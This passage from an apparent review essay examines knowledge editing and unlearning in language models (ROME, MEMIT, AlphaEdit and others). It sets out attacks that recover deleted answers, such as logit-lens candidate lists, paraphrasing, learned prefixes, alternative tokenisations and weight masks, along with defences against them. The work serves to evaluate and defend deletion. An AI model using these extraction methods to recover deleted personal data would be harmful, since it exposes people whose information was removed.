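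Li and colleagues found that the damage grows quickly as edits accumulate. ROME's retain score on Llama-2 fell from 0.27 after 20 edits to 0.04 after 40 and 0.01 after 80, which they attribute to excessive shifts in the weights. This fits the earlier finding that ROME had begun to deteriorate on GPT-J by 32 edits. Nishi and colleagues also cite research in which edited models forgot unrelated facts and became worse at reasoning.

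Some of the damage may instead come from the mismatched keys that could make a single edit wreck a model. Hossain and Kagal ran ROME through a software package called EasyEdit, as did Li and colleagues, and neither group mentions correcting the keys. The correction might have improved ROME's results, though it wouldn't stop the shifts from accumulating.

### AlphaEdit, WISE and GRACE

AlphaEdit keeps MEMIT's approach but restricts the directions in which an update can act. Let $K_0$ contain the keys of knowledge that the model should preserve. The eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^T$ with large eigenvalues are the directions that these keys use most. AlphaEdit projects the update onto the remaining directions, known as the null space. If $P$ is the projection and $\Delta$ the update, then

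$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 \approx WK_0$$

ROME and MEMIT only penalise changes to the outputs for old keys, whereas AlphaEdit nearly rules out such changes for the keys it protects. Wang and colleagues, who use the same kind of projection, show that the change to the protected outputs is at most $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times the size of the projected update, where $\gamma$ is the eigenvalue below which a direction counts as free.

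In the 2×2 example, $C$ has the eigenvalue 4 for the common direction $(1,0)$ and 1 for the rare direction $(0,1)$. If we protect only the common direction, the smallest update that makes $(1,1)$ return $(1,3)$ gives

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 3\end{pmatrix}$$

The output for $(1,0)$ is now the same as before the edit, whereas ROME left an error of 0.4. The error for the rare key $(0,1)$ is 2, compared with ROME's 1.6, so protecting common keys can increase the error for rare ones. If a fact's key lies entirely in the protected directions, no permitted update can change the output for it, a limit that Wang and colleagues also note for their method.

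Li and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit did so badly on contracts because fine-tuning stores knowledge differently from the original training. The protected directions may also have come from ordinary text, which would cover world facts but not synthetic contracts. The results for 40 deletions fit this second explanation, since AlphaEdit's score on the other contracts fell to 0.01 on Llama-2 while its score on world facts was still 0.73. To save computation, Li and colleagues reduced the sample used to estimate the statistics of the keys to 1,000 for both MEMIT and AlphaEdit. A larger sample might have protected more.

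WISE and GRACE store edits separately so that changes don't accumulate in the original weights. WISE stores them in a side memory, a set of extra parameters that the model uses when an edit seems relevant, while GRACE stores them in a codebook of keys and values.

Forgetting depends on whether the system detects that a question is one it should not answer. GRACE seldom did. It preserved the retained answers almost perfectly, but on Llama-2 its forget score was 0.65 for the original questions and 0.80 for reworded ones, close to the unedited model's 0.82. On the contracts, it forgot nothing. WISE forgot more in Li and colleagues' study, but in Hossain and Kagal's its edits never affected the generated answers. Both teams used EasyEdit, though they may have used different versions or settings.

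### Merging questions to make fewer edits

Because many questions can share a refusal, Li and colleagues could also make fewer edits. Their technique, query merging, joins several questions into one prompt and edits the model to answer the whole prompt with a single refusal. They tried it on 80 world facts with Llama-2.

| Questions per edit | Number of edits | ROME: forget | ROME: retain | MEMIT: forget | MEMIT: retain |
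|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.011 | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.018 | 0.418 | 0.073 | 0.705 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.045 | 0.667 | 0.054 | 0.700 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.139 | 0.678 | 0.308 | 0.789 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.612 | 0.791 | 0.587 | 0.827 |

With five questions per edit, ROME made the model forget nearly all 80 answers while keeping most of the others. The forget score was also low, at 0.033, when the questions were reworded. Li and colleagues combine forgetting and retention into one score with a maximum of 2. ROME scored 1.622, close to AlphaEdit without merging (1.636) and slightly above gradient difference (1.596).

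The damage seems to depend more on the number of edits than on the number of facts. Twenty ordinary ROME edits, covering 20 questions, left a retain score of 0.27, while twenty merged edits, covering 80 questions, left a score of 0.42. But merging too many questions made the edits ineffective. With ten questions per edit, ROME's forget score was 0.61, and Li and colleagues suggest that the model has difficulty retaining such long prompts.

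It is less clear why merging works. ROME takes its key from one subject, and its formula guarantees a new output only for that key. A merged prompt can contain five subjects, so the edit must also affect the other four keys if the model is to forget all five answers when asked each question separately. Such spillover usually damages retained facts too, yet most retained facts survived here. Li and colleagues could merge the questions because they share one refusal, but this does not explain why the effect spreads so selectively.

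### What happens to related facts

Random questions from a retain set may miss damage to facts that are logically connected to the edited one. In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to build knowledge graphs for economics, physics, history and biology, with broad concepts at the root and specific entities at the leaves. They changed facts at different levels and then asked multiple-choice questions about them, including reversed and multi-step questions. They tested 13 models with 1 billion to 123 billion parameters.

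Luo and colleagues compared AlphaEdit with ReLearn, an unlearning method that trains the model further. They did not test ROME, and both methods had to replace facts rather than leave them blank. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about deletion by ROME.

GPT-4o also judged the models' answers to open-ended questions. The table gives the percentage of answers with each fault, and an answer could have more than one.

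| Fault | AlphaEdit | ReLearn |
|---|---|---|
| The old knowledge remains | 20 | 35 |
| The change spreads to related facts by mistake | 35 | 15 |
| The new fact conflicts with related knowledge | 30 | 12 |
| Performance on unrelated tasks declines | 18 | 10 |
| The model follows instructions less well | 22 | 18 |
| The model makes up more facts | 5 | 4 |

AlphaEdit was better at changing the target but did more damage around it. Luo and colleagues contradict themselves about where this damage is worst. In their summary, they write that edits spread too far especially near the root of the graph, but in their results section they write that this happens especially at the lower levels.

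Edits could also fail to spread where they should. As Luo and colleagues used more training examples, answers to direct questions changed at first, but answers to reversed questions still reflected the old knowledge. After a deletion, a model could stop placing the Space Needle in Seattle but still name it when asked for a landmark there. ROME can have the same problem because its edits work in only one direction.

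Nishi and colleagues' artificial world suggests why related facts are hard to keep consistent. Its entities form a ring, and each has neighbours one to four steps away in each direction. If an edit gives entity 1 a new immediate neighbour, its two-step neighbour should change too, but the edit specifies only the first change. This mismatch causes distortion, and the researchers found something similar when they edited facts about the days of the week in Llama and Mamba models. Replacing an answer with "dummy" might cause the same kind of conflict, since the facts that imply the old answer remain.

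### Newer models

The ROME scores reported by Hossain and Kagal and by Li and colleagues all come from Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, small models released in 2023. Lin and colleagues' 2026 comparison includes newer models, but its ROME edits probably did not take effect, so the evidence on how well ROME makes models forget still comes from old models.

Li and colleagues tested two newer editing methods, AlphaEdit and WISE, on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, again with 40 world facts. AlphaEdit scored 0.52 on the forget set and 0.85 on the retain set, while WISE scored 0.37 and 0.59. AlphaEdit had made Llama-2 forget much more, with a forget score of 0.08, so good results on an older model may not carry over to a newer one.

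Wang and colleagues adapt null-space editing to unlearning without choosing a replacement answer, because they worry that training towards a fixed refusal encourages superficial suppression. They add a small matrix $U$, called an adapter, after the MLP layer in several middle layers. For each hidden vector from a forget example, they find a nearby vector that makes the old answer more likely, then change the adapter so that its output moves towards the opposite of that vector:

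$$\min_{E}\;\|(U+E)H_F + A_F\|_F^2 + \lambda\|E\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad E = EN$$

Here $H_F$ contains the original vectors, $A_F$ contains the vectors that favour the old answers, $E$ is the change to the adapter, and $N$ is a projection that protects retained knowledge.

On TOFU, Wang and colleagues again used Llama-2-7B, along with the even smaller Phi-1.5B, and did not compare their method with ROME or AlphaEdit. When they removed 5% of the authors, utility stayed close to the original model's, but no method passed the forget test. They also tested the 34-billion-parameter Yi-34B-Chat on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Unlearning reduced its accuracy from 75.3% to 45.2%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing, while its general knowledge score fell only from 72.6% to 71.0%.

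Ju and colleagues applied a similar projection to LoRA training on Llama-3.1-8B. When they removed 5% of TOFU's fictional authors, utility was 0.686 with the projection and 0.612 without it, but the method still failed the forget test. The method trains the model to give a safe reply and separately lowers the probability of the old answer. When they trained only the safe reply, the model learned to give replies close to the intended ones, but their measure of how much of the old answer remained extractable fell only from 0.96 before unlearning to 0.83.

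## Can the deleted answer still be extracted?

A model edited with ROME may still hold the deleted answer in a form that someone can extract, as may a model trained to give a safe reply. Patil and colleagues showed this for ROME in 2023, though the models they tested, GPT2-XL (2019), GPT-J (2021) and Llama-2-7B (2023), are now old. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026), which presents its own attack on edited models, credits them with exploring the problem first.

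### A deletion fails if the answer is on the list

Patil and colleagues assume that somebody uses the edited model to draw up a list of $B$ candidate answers. The deletion has failed if the old answer is anywhere on that list. For $N$ deleted facts with old answers $y_i$ and candidate lists $C_i$, the extraction rate is

$$\text{AttackSuccess@}B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[y_i \in C_i], \qquad |C_i| = B$$

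where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the answer is on the list and 0 otherwise. In most of the experiments $B$ is 20.

Earlier studies counted an extraction as successful only if the first guess was right. Patil and colleagues consider that too strict and describe three situations in which a list of candidates that includes the answer is enough. A thief may be able to check each candidate, for example by trying passwords until one works. A harasser looking for someone's email address may simply write to every address on the list. Finally, the person testing the deletion may be a regulator or the person who requested it. Someone who wanted their work address removed would be unlikely to consider it deleted if a known method reliably put it on a list of 20.

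The practical risk from a list of 20 guesses depends on how many an attacker can try. The figures for $B = 20$ overstate the risk to an account that locks after five wrong passwords, but a harasser with a mailing program could use a much longer list.

### Reading the layers and rewording the question

Patil and colleagues made their lists in two ways, one for people who have the model's weights and one for people who can only send prompts. According to Shankar and colleagues, most published evaluations of unlearning consider only the second group.

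The extraction method that requires the weights uses the "logit lens", an existing tool for interpreting models. The model's last step turns a hidden state into next-token probabilities. The logit lens applies that step at earlier layers to get a provisional prediction $D^{(\ell)}$ for each layer $\ell$. In an edited model, the old answer often becomes highly probable in the intermediate layers and then disappears before the last one, so a list compiled from the intermediate layers may contain it.

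Patil and colleagues compiled such lists in two ways. For GPT-J, they took either the four most probable tokens at each of five layers or the two tokens at each of ten layers whose probability had changed most from the layer before. They chose the layers by testing combinations on 100 other facts.

Someone without the weights can try to extract the deleted answer by rephrasing the prompt. A separate language model paraphrased the prompt four times, and the edited model gave five randomly sampled answers to each version. This works because edits don't carry over perfectly to new wordings, and because an unlikely answer has more chances to appear in 20 samples than in one.

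### What ROME left behind

The main experiments used GPT-J, with 587 facts from CounterFact and 454 from zsRE. Patil and colleagues deleted one fact at a time, so the results do not reflect damage from repeated edits. They included a fact only if GPT-J produced the answer when prompted and gave it a probability of at least 2%. Every answer was a single token.

By the usual measure, the edits worked almost perfectly. The rewrite score compares the probability of the edit target before and after the edit:

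$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

With "dummy" as the target answer, ROME scored 99.6% on CounterFact, so the edited model gave nearly all its probability to "dummy". But the old answer still appeared among 20 candidates taken from the hidden states for up to 38% of the facts, and among 20 answers to reworded prompts for 29%. With only one candidate from the hidden states, it was recovered for 18%. Using more than 20 candidates hardly raised these rates.

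The table gives the extraction rates at $B = 20$ as percentages. "Likely" and "changing" are the two ways of picking tokens from the hidden states. "Neighbours" is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on CounterFact prompts that share the deleted fact's relation and answer. The last three objectives for ROME are defences that Patil and colleagues designed against these extractions.

| Method and objective | CounterFact: likely | CounterFact: changing | CounterFact: reworded | Neighbours | zsRE: likely | zsRE: changing | zsRE: reworded |
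|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, "dummy" | 36.8 | 37.7 | 29.0 | 3.8 | 36.8 | 59.1 | 13.0 |
| ROME, fact erasure | 22.2 | 25.4 | 22.8 | 8.7 | 41.4 | 43.8 | 15.6 |
| ROME, false answer | 99.2 | 99.8 | 20.1 | 9.6 | 20.7 | 45.1 | 10.4 |
| ROME, margin | 4.4 | 20.3 | 27.8 | 6.4 | 31.3 | 56.8 | 18.5 |
| ROME, maximum entropy | 1.7 | 2.4 | 27.9 | 6.3 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 18.5 |
| ROME, paraphrases | 56.4 | 60.7 | 29.3 | 6.2 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 29.1 |
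| MEMIT, "dummy" | 67.1 | 72.6 | 49.3 | 1.0 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 29.3 |
| MEMIT, maximum entropy | 34.2 | 39.0 | 50.8 | 3.3 | 39.9 | 38.1 | 29.7 |

The 38% in Patil and colleagues' summary is the share of answers recovered from the hidden states after ROME edits on CounterFact. On zsRE, 59% were recovered after the same kind of edit. With MEMIT, the share rose to as much as 89%, but its edits were also weaker, with a rewrite score of 87.5% on CounterFact. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the difference between the two methods.

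Judging how much an edit achieved requires GPT-J's extraction rates before any deletion, which we can estimate roughly from a failed experiment in the paper's appendix. Constrained fine-tuning with the maximum-entropy objective had no effect, with a rewrite score of 0.00 and no change to other answers. The resulting model's extraction rates, 99.3% and 96.9% from the hidden states and 75.8% from rewording, are therefore close to those of an unedited model. ROME's "dummy" edits cut all three rates by a little over 60% relative to these figures, which is a real effect but far from deletion.

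On CounterFact, inserting a false answer did not hide the old one in the hidden states, where the extraction rates of 99% and nearly 100% matched those of the unedited model. Only the rate for reworded prompts fell. On zsRE, the same objective did better than "dummy" on every test, so it is hard to say which target is safer in general.

After the "dummy" edits on GPT2-XL, 28% to 34% of answers could be recovered from the hidden states and under 6% by rewording. On Llama-2-7B, the newest model, the hidden-state and rewording rates were all between 56% and 63%. ROME worked less well on that model, with a rewrite score of 74.6%, so weak edits may explain part of the leakage. They can't explain all of it, because fact erasure scored 98.5% on the same model and rewording still recovered 51% of the answers.

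### Defences

The most successful defence acts on the intermediate layers as well as the output. In place of a target such as "dummy", the editor maximises the average entropy of the provisional predictions over a set of layers $L$:

$$-\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L}\sum_{y} D^{(\ell)}_y \log D^{(\ell)}_y$$

Here $D^{(\ell)}_y$ is the probability of token $y$ at layer $\ell$. Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely, so the edit pushes these layers towards giving every token the same probability. On GPT-J with ROME, this cut the share of answers recovered from the hidden states to about 2% on CounterFact. It didn't protect against rewording, which still recovered 28% of the answers. The loss of accuracy on neighbouring facts also rose from 3.8 points to 6.3.

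The defence worked about as well on Llama-2-7B, but on GPT2-XL the lists of changing tokens still contained 41% of the answers, the same share as with plain fact erasure. With MEMIT on GPT-J, an attacker could still recover more than a third of the answers from the hidden states.

A narrower defence, the margin objective, only pushes the old answer below the top few tokens at each chosen layer. On CounterFact, it worked well against the attack it was built to defeat, which uses lists of likely tokens, but much less well against lists of changing tokens. An editor who blocks one known attack can easily leave the model open to a similar one. Patil and colleagues compare this with other security problems in which defences are always catching up with new attacks.

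Patil and colleagues tried to defend against rewording by minimising the old answer's probability on the original prompt and five paraphrases at once. This worked only if the attacker used exactly those paraphrases. Rewording attacks still succeeded 29.3% of the time on CounterFact, almost the same rate as with "dummy", and recovery from the hidden states was higher than before. More forceful edits lowered the success rate of rewording, but they also reduced accuracy by 27.8 points on neighbouring facts and 4.7 points on random ones.

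ROME's edit can fail on a paraphrased question because the subject's key depends on the words before it, and a paraphrase may change those words or move the subject to the end of the sentence. This is somewhat surprising, since ROME ties its edit to the subject and not to the wording of the question. Even when the edit carries over to the paraphrase, repeated sampling may still produce the old answer.

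### How much of this is guessing?

The extraction rates would be easier to interpret if we knew how often 20 candidates from a model that never learned the fact would include the right answer. Patil and colleagues didn't test this. They removed unknown facts from the data, reasoning that it makes sense to delete or extract only what a model knows. That is a reasonable way to choose what to delete, but without the comparison we can't tell how many of the successful extractions were guesses.

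Some deleted answers are easy to guess. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (Baser, Yeo and colleagues, 2026), a later study of edited models, reproduces several prompts from its CounterFact data. One is "Koke plays as", with the answer "midfielder". A list of 20 guesses has room for every position in football, so a model with no information about Koke could get this right. Another is "Boeing KC-46 is a product of", which contains its own answer, so no edit could stop a person from guessing it. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* reports that the whole dataset has only 34 types of relation. Some of these have few plausible answers.

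However, lists from the hidden states can contain word fragments and other tokens that no person would guess, which waste some of the 20 places. The guess rate could be anywhere from negligible to substantial, and it probably differs between the hidden states and the reworded prompts.

A little algebra shows why this matters. Suppose that a fraction $r$ of the facts truly survives the edit in recoverable form, and that the list contains the answer to each of the others with probability $g$ by guesswork. Then the measured rate is

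$$r + (1 - r)\,g$$

With a measured rate of 37.7%, a guess rate of 10% would mean that 31% of the facts survived. A guess rate of 20% would lower this to 22%, and one of 30% to 11%. Even 11% would be a failure for a method meant to delete facts, but a much smaller one than 37.7%.

The maximum-entropy defence also destroys the model's guesses, so the 2% rate under it doesn't show that guessing contributes almost nothing. A model that had never learned where the Space Needle is would still rank cities above other words after "the city of", whereas a layer trained towards maximum entropy ranks all words equally. Twenty tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 50,000 would include the answer 0.04% of the time. The defence may well leave less trace of the answer than there would be in a model that never saw the fact.

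The false-answer edits are better evidence that the old answers survive. After these edits on CounterFact, the old answer appeared on 99% of the lists. Guessing could hardly achieve that, so the old answers were clearly still readable in GPT-J's hidden states. For the "dummy" edits, how much remained is uncertain because the control is missing.

Such a control would be feasible with TOFU, for example, by running the same extraction on the edited and retrained models. A check that needs less compute would measure how often the list for one fact contains the answer to another fact with the same relation, such as the city of a different tower.

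The control matters for measuring deletion, but not for measuring exposure. A person whose work address is on the list is exposed whether the model remembered it or inferred it from their employer's name, so Patil and colleagues' criterion is a sound measure of exposure. It is an incomplete measure of deletion because a model that was never trained on the address could also fail it.

### Longer answers and unknown questions

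Restricting answers to one token made it easy to check whether a list contained the answer, but the information people most want deleted, such as phone numbers and home addresses, usually takes several tokens. An attacker with 20 candidates for each of five tokens, and no way of telling which belong together, would have 3.2 million combinations to try. Guesswork would also contribute much less to the success rate. Both points suggest that extraction would succeed less often for long answers.

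An edit that suppresses the start of an address may do little to suppress the rest, so an attacker who recovers the first token can add it to the prompt and let the model continue. Patil and colleagues expect that their method would extend to longer answers by decoding one token after another, but they did not try it.

*Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* objects instead that the extraction starts from the exact prompt used in the edit, which it calls a strong assumption that seldom holds in practice. This objection has some force when the attacker is a stranger, who may not know that the model ever held a particular person's address. It is weaker when the attacker has a target in mind, because "The home address of" followed by a name is easy to guess, and it doesn't apply when the person who requested the deletion runs the test.

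### Newer models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 recovered old answers from newer models. They don't repeat Patil and colleagues' procedure, and each counts success differently.

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* reverses edits using only the weights. It splits the edited matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices, ordered by size, and drops the largest few, on the theory that a ROME edit shows up mainly in those. The researchers tested this on 310 single ROME edits. The model's next token matched the original model's in 94.5% of cases for GPT2-XL, 80% for GPT-J, 80% for Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and 63% for Qwen2.5 (7 billion). These figures are slightly too high because they come from the best of 15 settings tried on the same edits. The setting mattered a great deal for Llama 3, where dropping only the largest matrix restored the original token in 5% of cases.

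Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, trained a single mask to select which entries of an edited matrix to set to zero. They trained it on 3,000 edits and applied it to 1,700 others with the same ten relations. After ROME edits, the models almost never ranked the old answer above the new one. With the mask, they ranked the old answer higher for 82% of the unseen edits on GPT-2 XL, 79% on LLaMA-3.2 (3 billion parameters) and 68% on Qwen-2.5.

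Random guessing between two answers would be right about half the time, so correct guesses are a bigger problem here than in a list of 20. But we would expect a score of roughly 82% if the mask undid the edits completely. In Meng and colleagues' tests, the unedited GPT-2 XL gave the true object a higher probability than the false one in only 78% of CounterFact records.

The remaining studies leave the weights unchanged, and neither tested ROME. Baser, Yeo and colleagues trained a prefix, a sequence of 16 vectors placed before the prompt, to bring back the old answers to 1,000 edited facts. They then tested it on 1,000 facts not used in training, using GPT2-XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 and five editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. On average, the prefix restored the original model's top prediction for 80% of the new facts, and a version made of ordinary text did so for 49%. Anyone can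 paste such a text into a chat window, but finding it requires gradients through the edited model and a set of known old answers.

Baser and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the 80% as recovered facts. The figure measures agreement with the original model's next token, whether or not that token begins a true answer. They found that only 21.7% of the unedited GPT2-XL's continuations were correct, so many of the predictions that the prefix restored on this model were probably not facts.

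Baser and colleagues also tried the prefixes on unedited models, and the share of correct answers rose from 35.8% to 55.1%, so the prefix evidently does more than undo edits. They think it draws out facts that the model knows but usually fails to state. It may also teach the model to answer immediately with a name, or which answers are common for each relation. The share of continuations that began with the correct answer rose even more, from 21.1% to 50.9%, which suggests that the format plays a part. Measuring how much the prefix contributes by itself would require testing it on a model that had never learned the facts.

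*The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) shows that dividing the same text into tokens differently can bring back a deleted answer. Models normally receive only the standard division, and the edits are made using that division too. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can give it a different one. Across five models with 8 to 13 billion parameters and six editing or unlearning methods, 38.6% of randomly chosen alternative divisions brought back the old answer.

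They also developed a way to select promising divisions, which put the old answer among the five most frequent candidates for 74.5% of facts, compared with 36.9% for random selection. This is a much stricter test than Patil and colleagues' list of 20 candidates. The experiments covered only facts that the models had answered correctly before the edit, so they lack the same control.

| Study | Editing methods | What the extraction changes | What counts as recovery | Rate |
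|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patil and colleagues | ROME, "dummy" target (GPT-J, CounterFact) | Nothing, or the wording of the prompt | Old answer among 20 candidates | 29–38% |
| *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* | ROME | The edited weights | Same next token as the original model | 63–94% |
| Holmov and colleagues | ROME | The edited weights | Old answer more probable than the new one | 68–82% |
| Baser and colleagues (learned prefix) | Five others, including MEMIT | The input | Same next token as the original model | 80%, or 49% with text only |
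| Baser and colleagues (token divisions) | Six others, including MEMIT | The division into tokens | Old answer among 5 candidates | 74.5% |

Extraction rates have not fallen on newer models, and most are higher than those of 2023. But the later studies use stronger extraction methods, and their edits mostly replace one answer with another, as in an ordinary update. When Patil and colleagues used ROME on CounterFact facts in GPT-J, such replacements almost always left the old answer in the hidden states, while "dummy" edits did so for fewer than 40% of facts. On Llama-2-7B, the rates for both kinds of edit were between 62% and 65%. A ROME edit designed for forgetting might leak less on Llama 3 or Qwen2.5 than the later studies suggest, but the Llama-2 results give little reason to count on it.

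## Does the edit erase the stored fact or mask it?

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as evidence that a fact is stored in the layer they edited. If it were stored only there, rewriting the layer could remove the fact as well as the answer. But researchers have since recovered old answers from edited models, which suggests that the edits did not fully remove the facts. These recoveries don't show what the edits did to the weights that stored the facts, or whether they changed those weights at all.

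### Controlling an answer and storing it

A successful edit doesn't prove that the edited layer stored the fact. The hidden state is a running sum of what all the layers add, so one layer can change the answer by adding a vector large enough to outweigh the rest, wherever the fact is stored.

The best-known objection comes from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase and colleagues, 2023), which found that causal tracing is a poor guide to which layer is best to edit. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as no causal relation between an edit's success and whether it targets the parameters a localisation method selects. It adds that Lee and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion about unlearning.

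Meng and colleagues' edits generalised best in the middle layers, where their average traces also peaked. This gives tracing some support, but an average over 1,000 facts can peak in the right region even if the trace of a single fact gives little help in choosing a layer for it. In Sen Sharma and colleagues' work on Mamba, tracing didn't settle which matrix to edit. Tracing and editing may also both work but measure different things, neither of which is where training put the fact.

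Testing whether a localisation method finds where a fact is stored requires a model in which we already know the location. Without such a model, as Boglioni and colleagues point out, comparing one method's results with another's only shows whether the two agree.

### Facts planted in known weights

Boglioni and colleagues built such models by further training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on a mix of ordinary text and the invented personal details of 1,200 people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights, excluding the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two layers. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change all of them. When each group was assigned only 1% or 2% of the weights, the models did not memorise enough.

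Three of the groups contain the people to forget. If $M$ is the set of their weights and $s_i$ is a score for how much an unlearning method changed weight $i$, the method's precision is

$$\Pr\left[s_i > s_j \mid i \in M,\; j \notin M\right]$$

A method that ignores location scores 0.5, and a perfectly targeted one scores 1. Boglioni and colleagues tried several ways of calculating $s_i$ and reported each method's best result.

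They tested AlphaEdit but not ROME. The table shows their results for email addresses. "Forget" and "keep" are the percentages of answer tokens that the model still predicts correctly for the people it should forget and for those it should keep. MemFlex uses gradients to choose which parts of the model to train, and SimNPO is a fine-tuning method that makes the old answers less likely. OracleGrad applies gradient difference only to the weights in $M$, which would be unknown in practice.

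| Method | 1B: forget | 1B: keep | 1B: precision | 7B: forget | 7B: keep | 7B: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | 0.500 | 37.1 | 69.2 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | 0.500 | 1.6 | 100.0 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 | 100.0 | 0.515 | 9.8 | 100.0 | 0.512 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6 | 100.0 | 0.915 | 1.6 | 100.0 | 0.911 |

AlphaEdit did badly even on outputs. On the smaller model, it did slightly more damage to the answers it should have kept than to the ones it should have removed.

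AlphaEdit's precision of 0.500 is weaker evidence against it, because the test almost guarantees that score. Suppose we used ROME on one of these models. The change to the entry in row $a$ and column $b$ of $W$ would be $\Lambda_a r_b$, where $r = C^{-1}k_*$. Since the planted weights are scattered at random, about 15% of every row and every column belongs to $M$. No choice of $\Lambda$ and $r$ could make the changes noticeably larger on those entries than on the others, so ROME would score about 0.5 however well it erased the fact. AlphaEdit's updates are sums of a limited number of such matrices, so they can target those entries only slightly better. Ordinary training may also store facts in a more orderly way than a random mask does, or spread them more widely. Boglioni and colleagues concede that storage may not be very localised in ordinary models.

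Boglioni and colleagues' test of whether the details could return is more informative. They fine-tuned the treated models on other people's details, then counted how many of the 100 forgotten people had their details leaked at least once in 200 attempts. Many email addresses leaked after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO and fewest after OracleGrad. They conclude that precision is linked to real erasure. But for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO resisted this attack as well as OracleGrad did, even though its precision was barely above chance. Changing the right weights may help, but it doesn't seem to be necessary.

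### One mask for many edits

ROME's formula shows how little of the matrix an edit overwrites. Keys whose product with $r$ is zero keep their old output, and in GPT-2 XL such keys fill 6,399 of the 6,400 dimensions. Even the edited subject's key lies partly among them. If we split $k_*$ into a part $k_\parallel$ along $r$ and a part $k_\perp$ at right angles to it, then

$$\hat{W}k_* = Wk_\perp + \hat{W}k_\parallel$$

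The edited matrix still computes $Wk_\perp$, a piece of its old output for the Space Needle, and then adds the vector that brings the total to $v_*$. We can't tell from the formula whether that piece is enough to produce "Seattle", and the other layers may supply the answer even if it isn't.

Holmov and colleagues looked for this kind of masking in their shared-mask experiment. Every ROME edit has its own key and value. If different edits worked through entirely different weights, a mask trained on some of them should fail on the rest.

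The mask was trained to make the old answer at least 20 times as probable as the new one while zeroing at most a tenth of the weights and otherwise keeping the model's predictions close to the original's. It succeeded on 83% to 90% of the ROME edits used in training, depending on the model, and did almost as well on unseen edits to GPT-2 XL.

A mask with about a million zeros could also learn which answers are common for the ten relations in its training data. Holmov and colleagues therefore tested the mask on 1,000 edits with ten other relations. The mask made the old answer more probable than the new one in 77% of cases on GPT-2 XL and 59% on LLaMA-3.2. The GPT-2 XL result is good evidence that the mask undoes edits in general, but the LLaMA-3.2 result is not far above the 50% we might expect if the mask removed the new answer without bringing back the old one.

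The mask mostly removes weights that ROME changed relatively little. In GPT-2 XL, the average change at the masked positions was a tenth of the average for the whole matrix. The mask concentrates on a few of the layer's 1,600 output dimensions and zeroes almost three-quarters of the weights in one of them.

Holmov and colleagues also kept the mask on while making new ROME edits. The success rate fell from 98% to 38%, which they interpret as proof that edits need these weights. But zeroing any tenth of a matrix would disturb an edit, so a comparison with a random mask of the same size would show how much of the drop is due to these particular weights.

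### Excess attention

To explain why one mask works on so many edits, Holmov and colleagues measured how much each attention and MLP layer adds to the logit of an answer. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer contributed 4.55 to the new answer, 35 times the baseline of 0.13. Later attention layers also contributed far more than usual, while later MLP layers behaved much the same for the edited fact as for the original.

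They argue that the edited layer writes an oversized signal at the subject's last token, and that later attention layers carry this signal to the end of the prompt, where it drowns out the old answer. When they applied the mask, the oversized signal and the extra attention contributions disappeared, while most of the MLP contributions hardly changed. They conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress knowledge rather than overwrite it.

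Holmov and colleagues describe the same route that Meng and colleagues proposed for ordinary recall, but the size of the signal is new. They call the edit's effect "hijacking" attention, but they measured contributions to a logit, which also grow if a layer applies the same attention weights to a much larger vector. The evidence therefore supports an unusually strong signal more directly than it supports a change in what the model attends to.

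The evidence from LLaMA-3.2 is harder to interpret. Attention contributions rose sharply in layers 19 to 21, but the average probability of the new answer after editing was only 0.02%, compared with 87% in GPT-2 XL. Such an improbable answer can hardly be masking the original fact. The probability may have been measured for a different token from the one that begins the model's answer.

Still, the mask experiment supports the paper's conclusion. On unseen edits with familiar relations, the mask restored the original model's top prediction in 66% to 77% of cases. The mask can only set weights to zero, so it can't supply the model's original answer for each new subject. Much of that information must therefore have survived the edit.

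### When the prompt contains the old answer

An edited model can also return to the old answer without any change to its weights. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to an ordinary prompt but the old one when certain text comes first. They edited a model to name Donald Trump as the US president instead of Joe Biden. The edit appeared to work, but when they put "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the prompt, the model answered "Joe Biden".

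Xie and colleagues tried three kinds of opening text: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, and a question like the one about Biden. After ROME edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model returned to the old answer in 55% of cases with the summary, 62% with the repeated answer and 38% with the question, although every edit had worked on the plain prompt. For AlphaEdit, the rates were 73%, 68% and 35%. They filtered their test set for cases that showed the problem, so these rates don't describe a typical edit.

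All three kinds of text give the model the old answer or a description of it. A model with no training data about the Space Needle might well complete "Seattle. Seattle. Seattle. The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle" by copying. Repeating the test with a third city, such as Denver, could separate copying from recall. If the edited model switched to "Denver" as readily as to "Seattle", the test would show only that the edit is easy to disturb.

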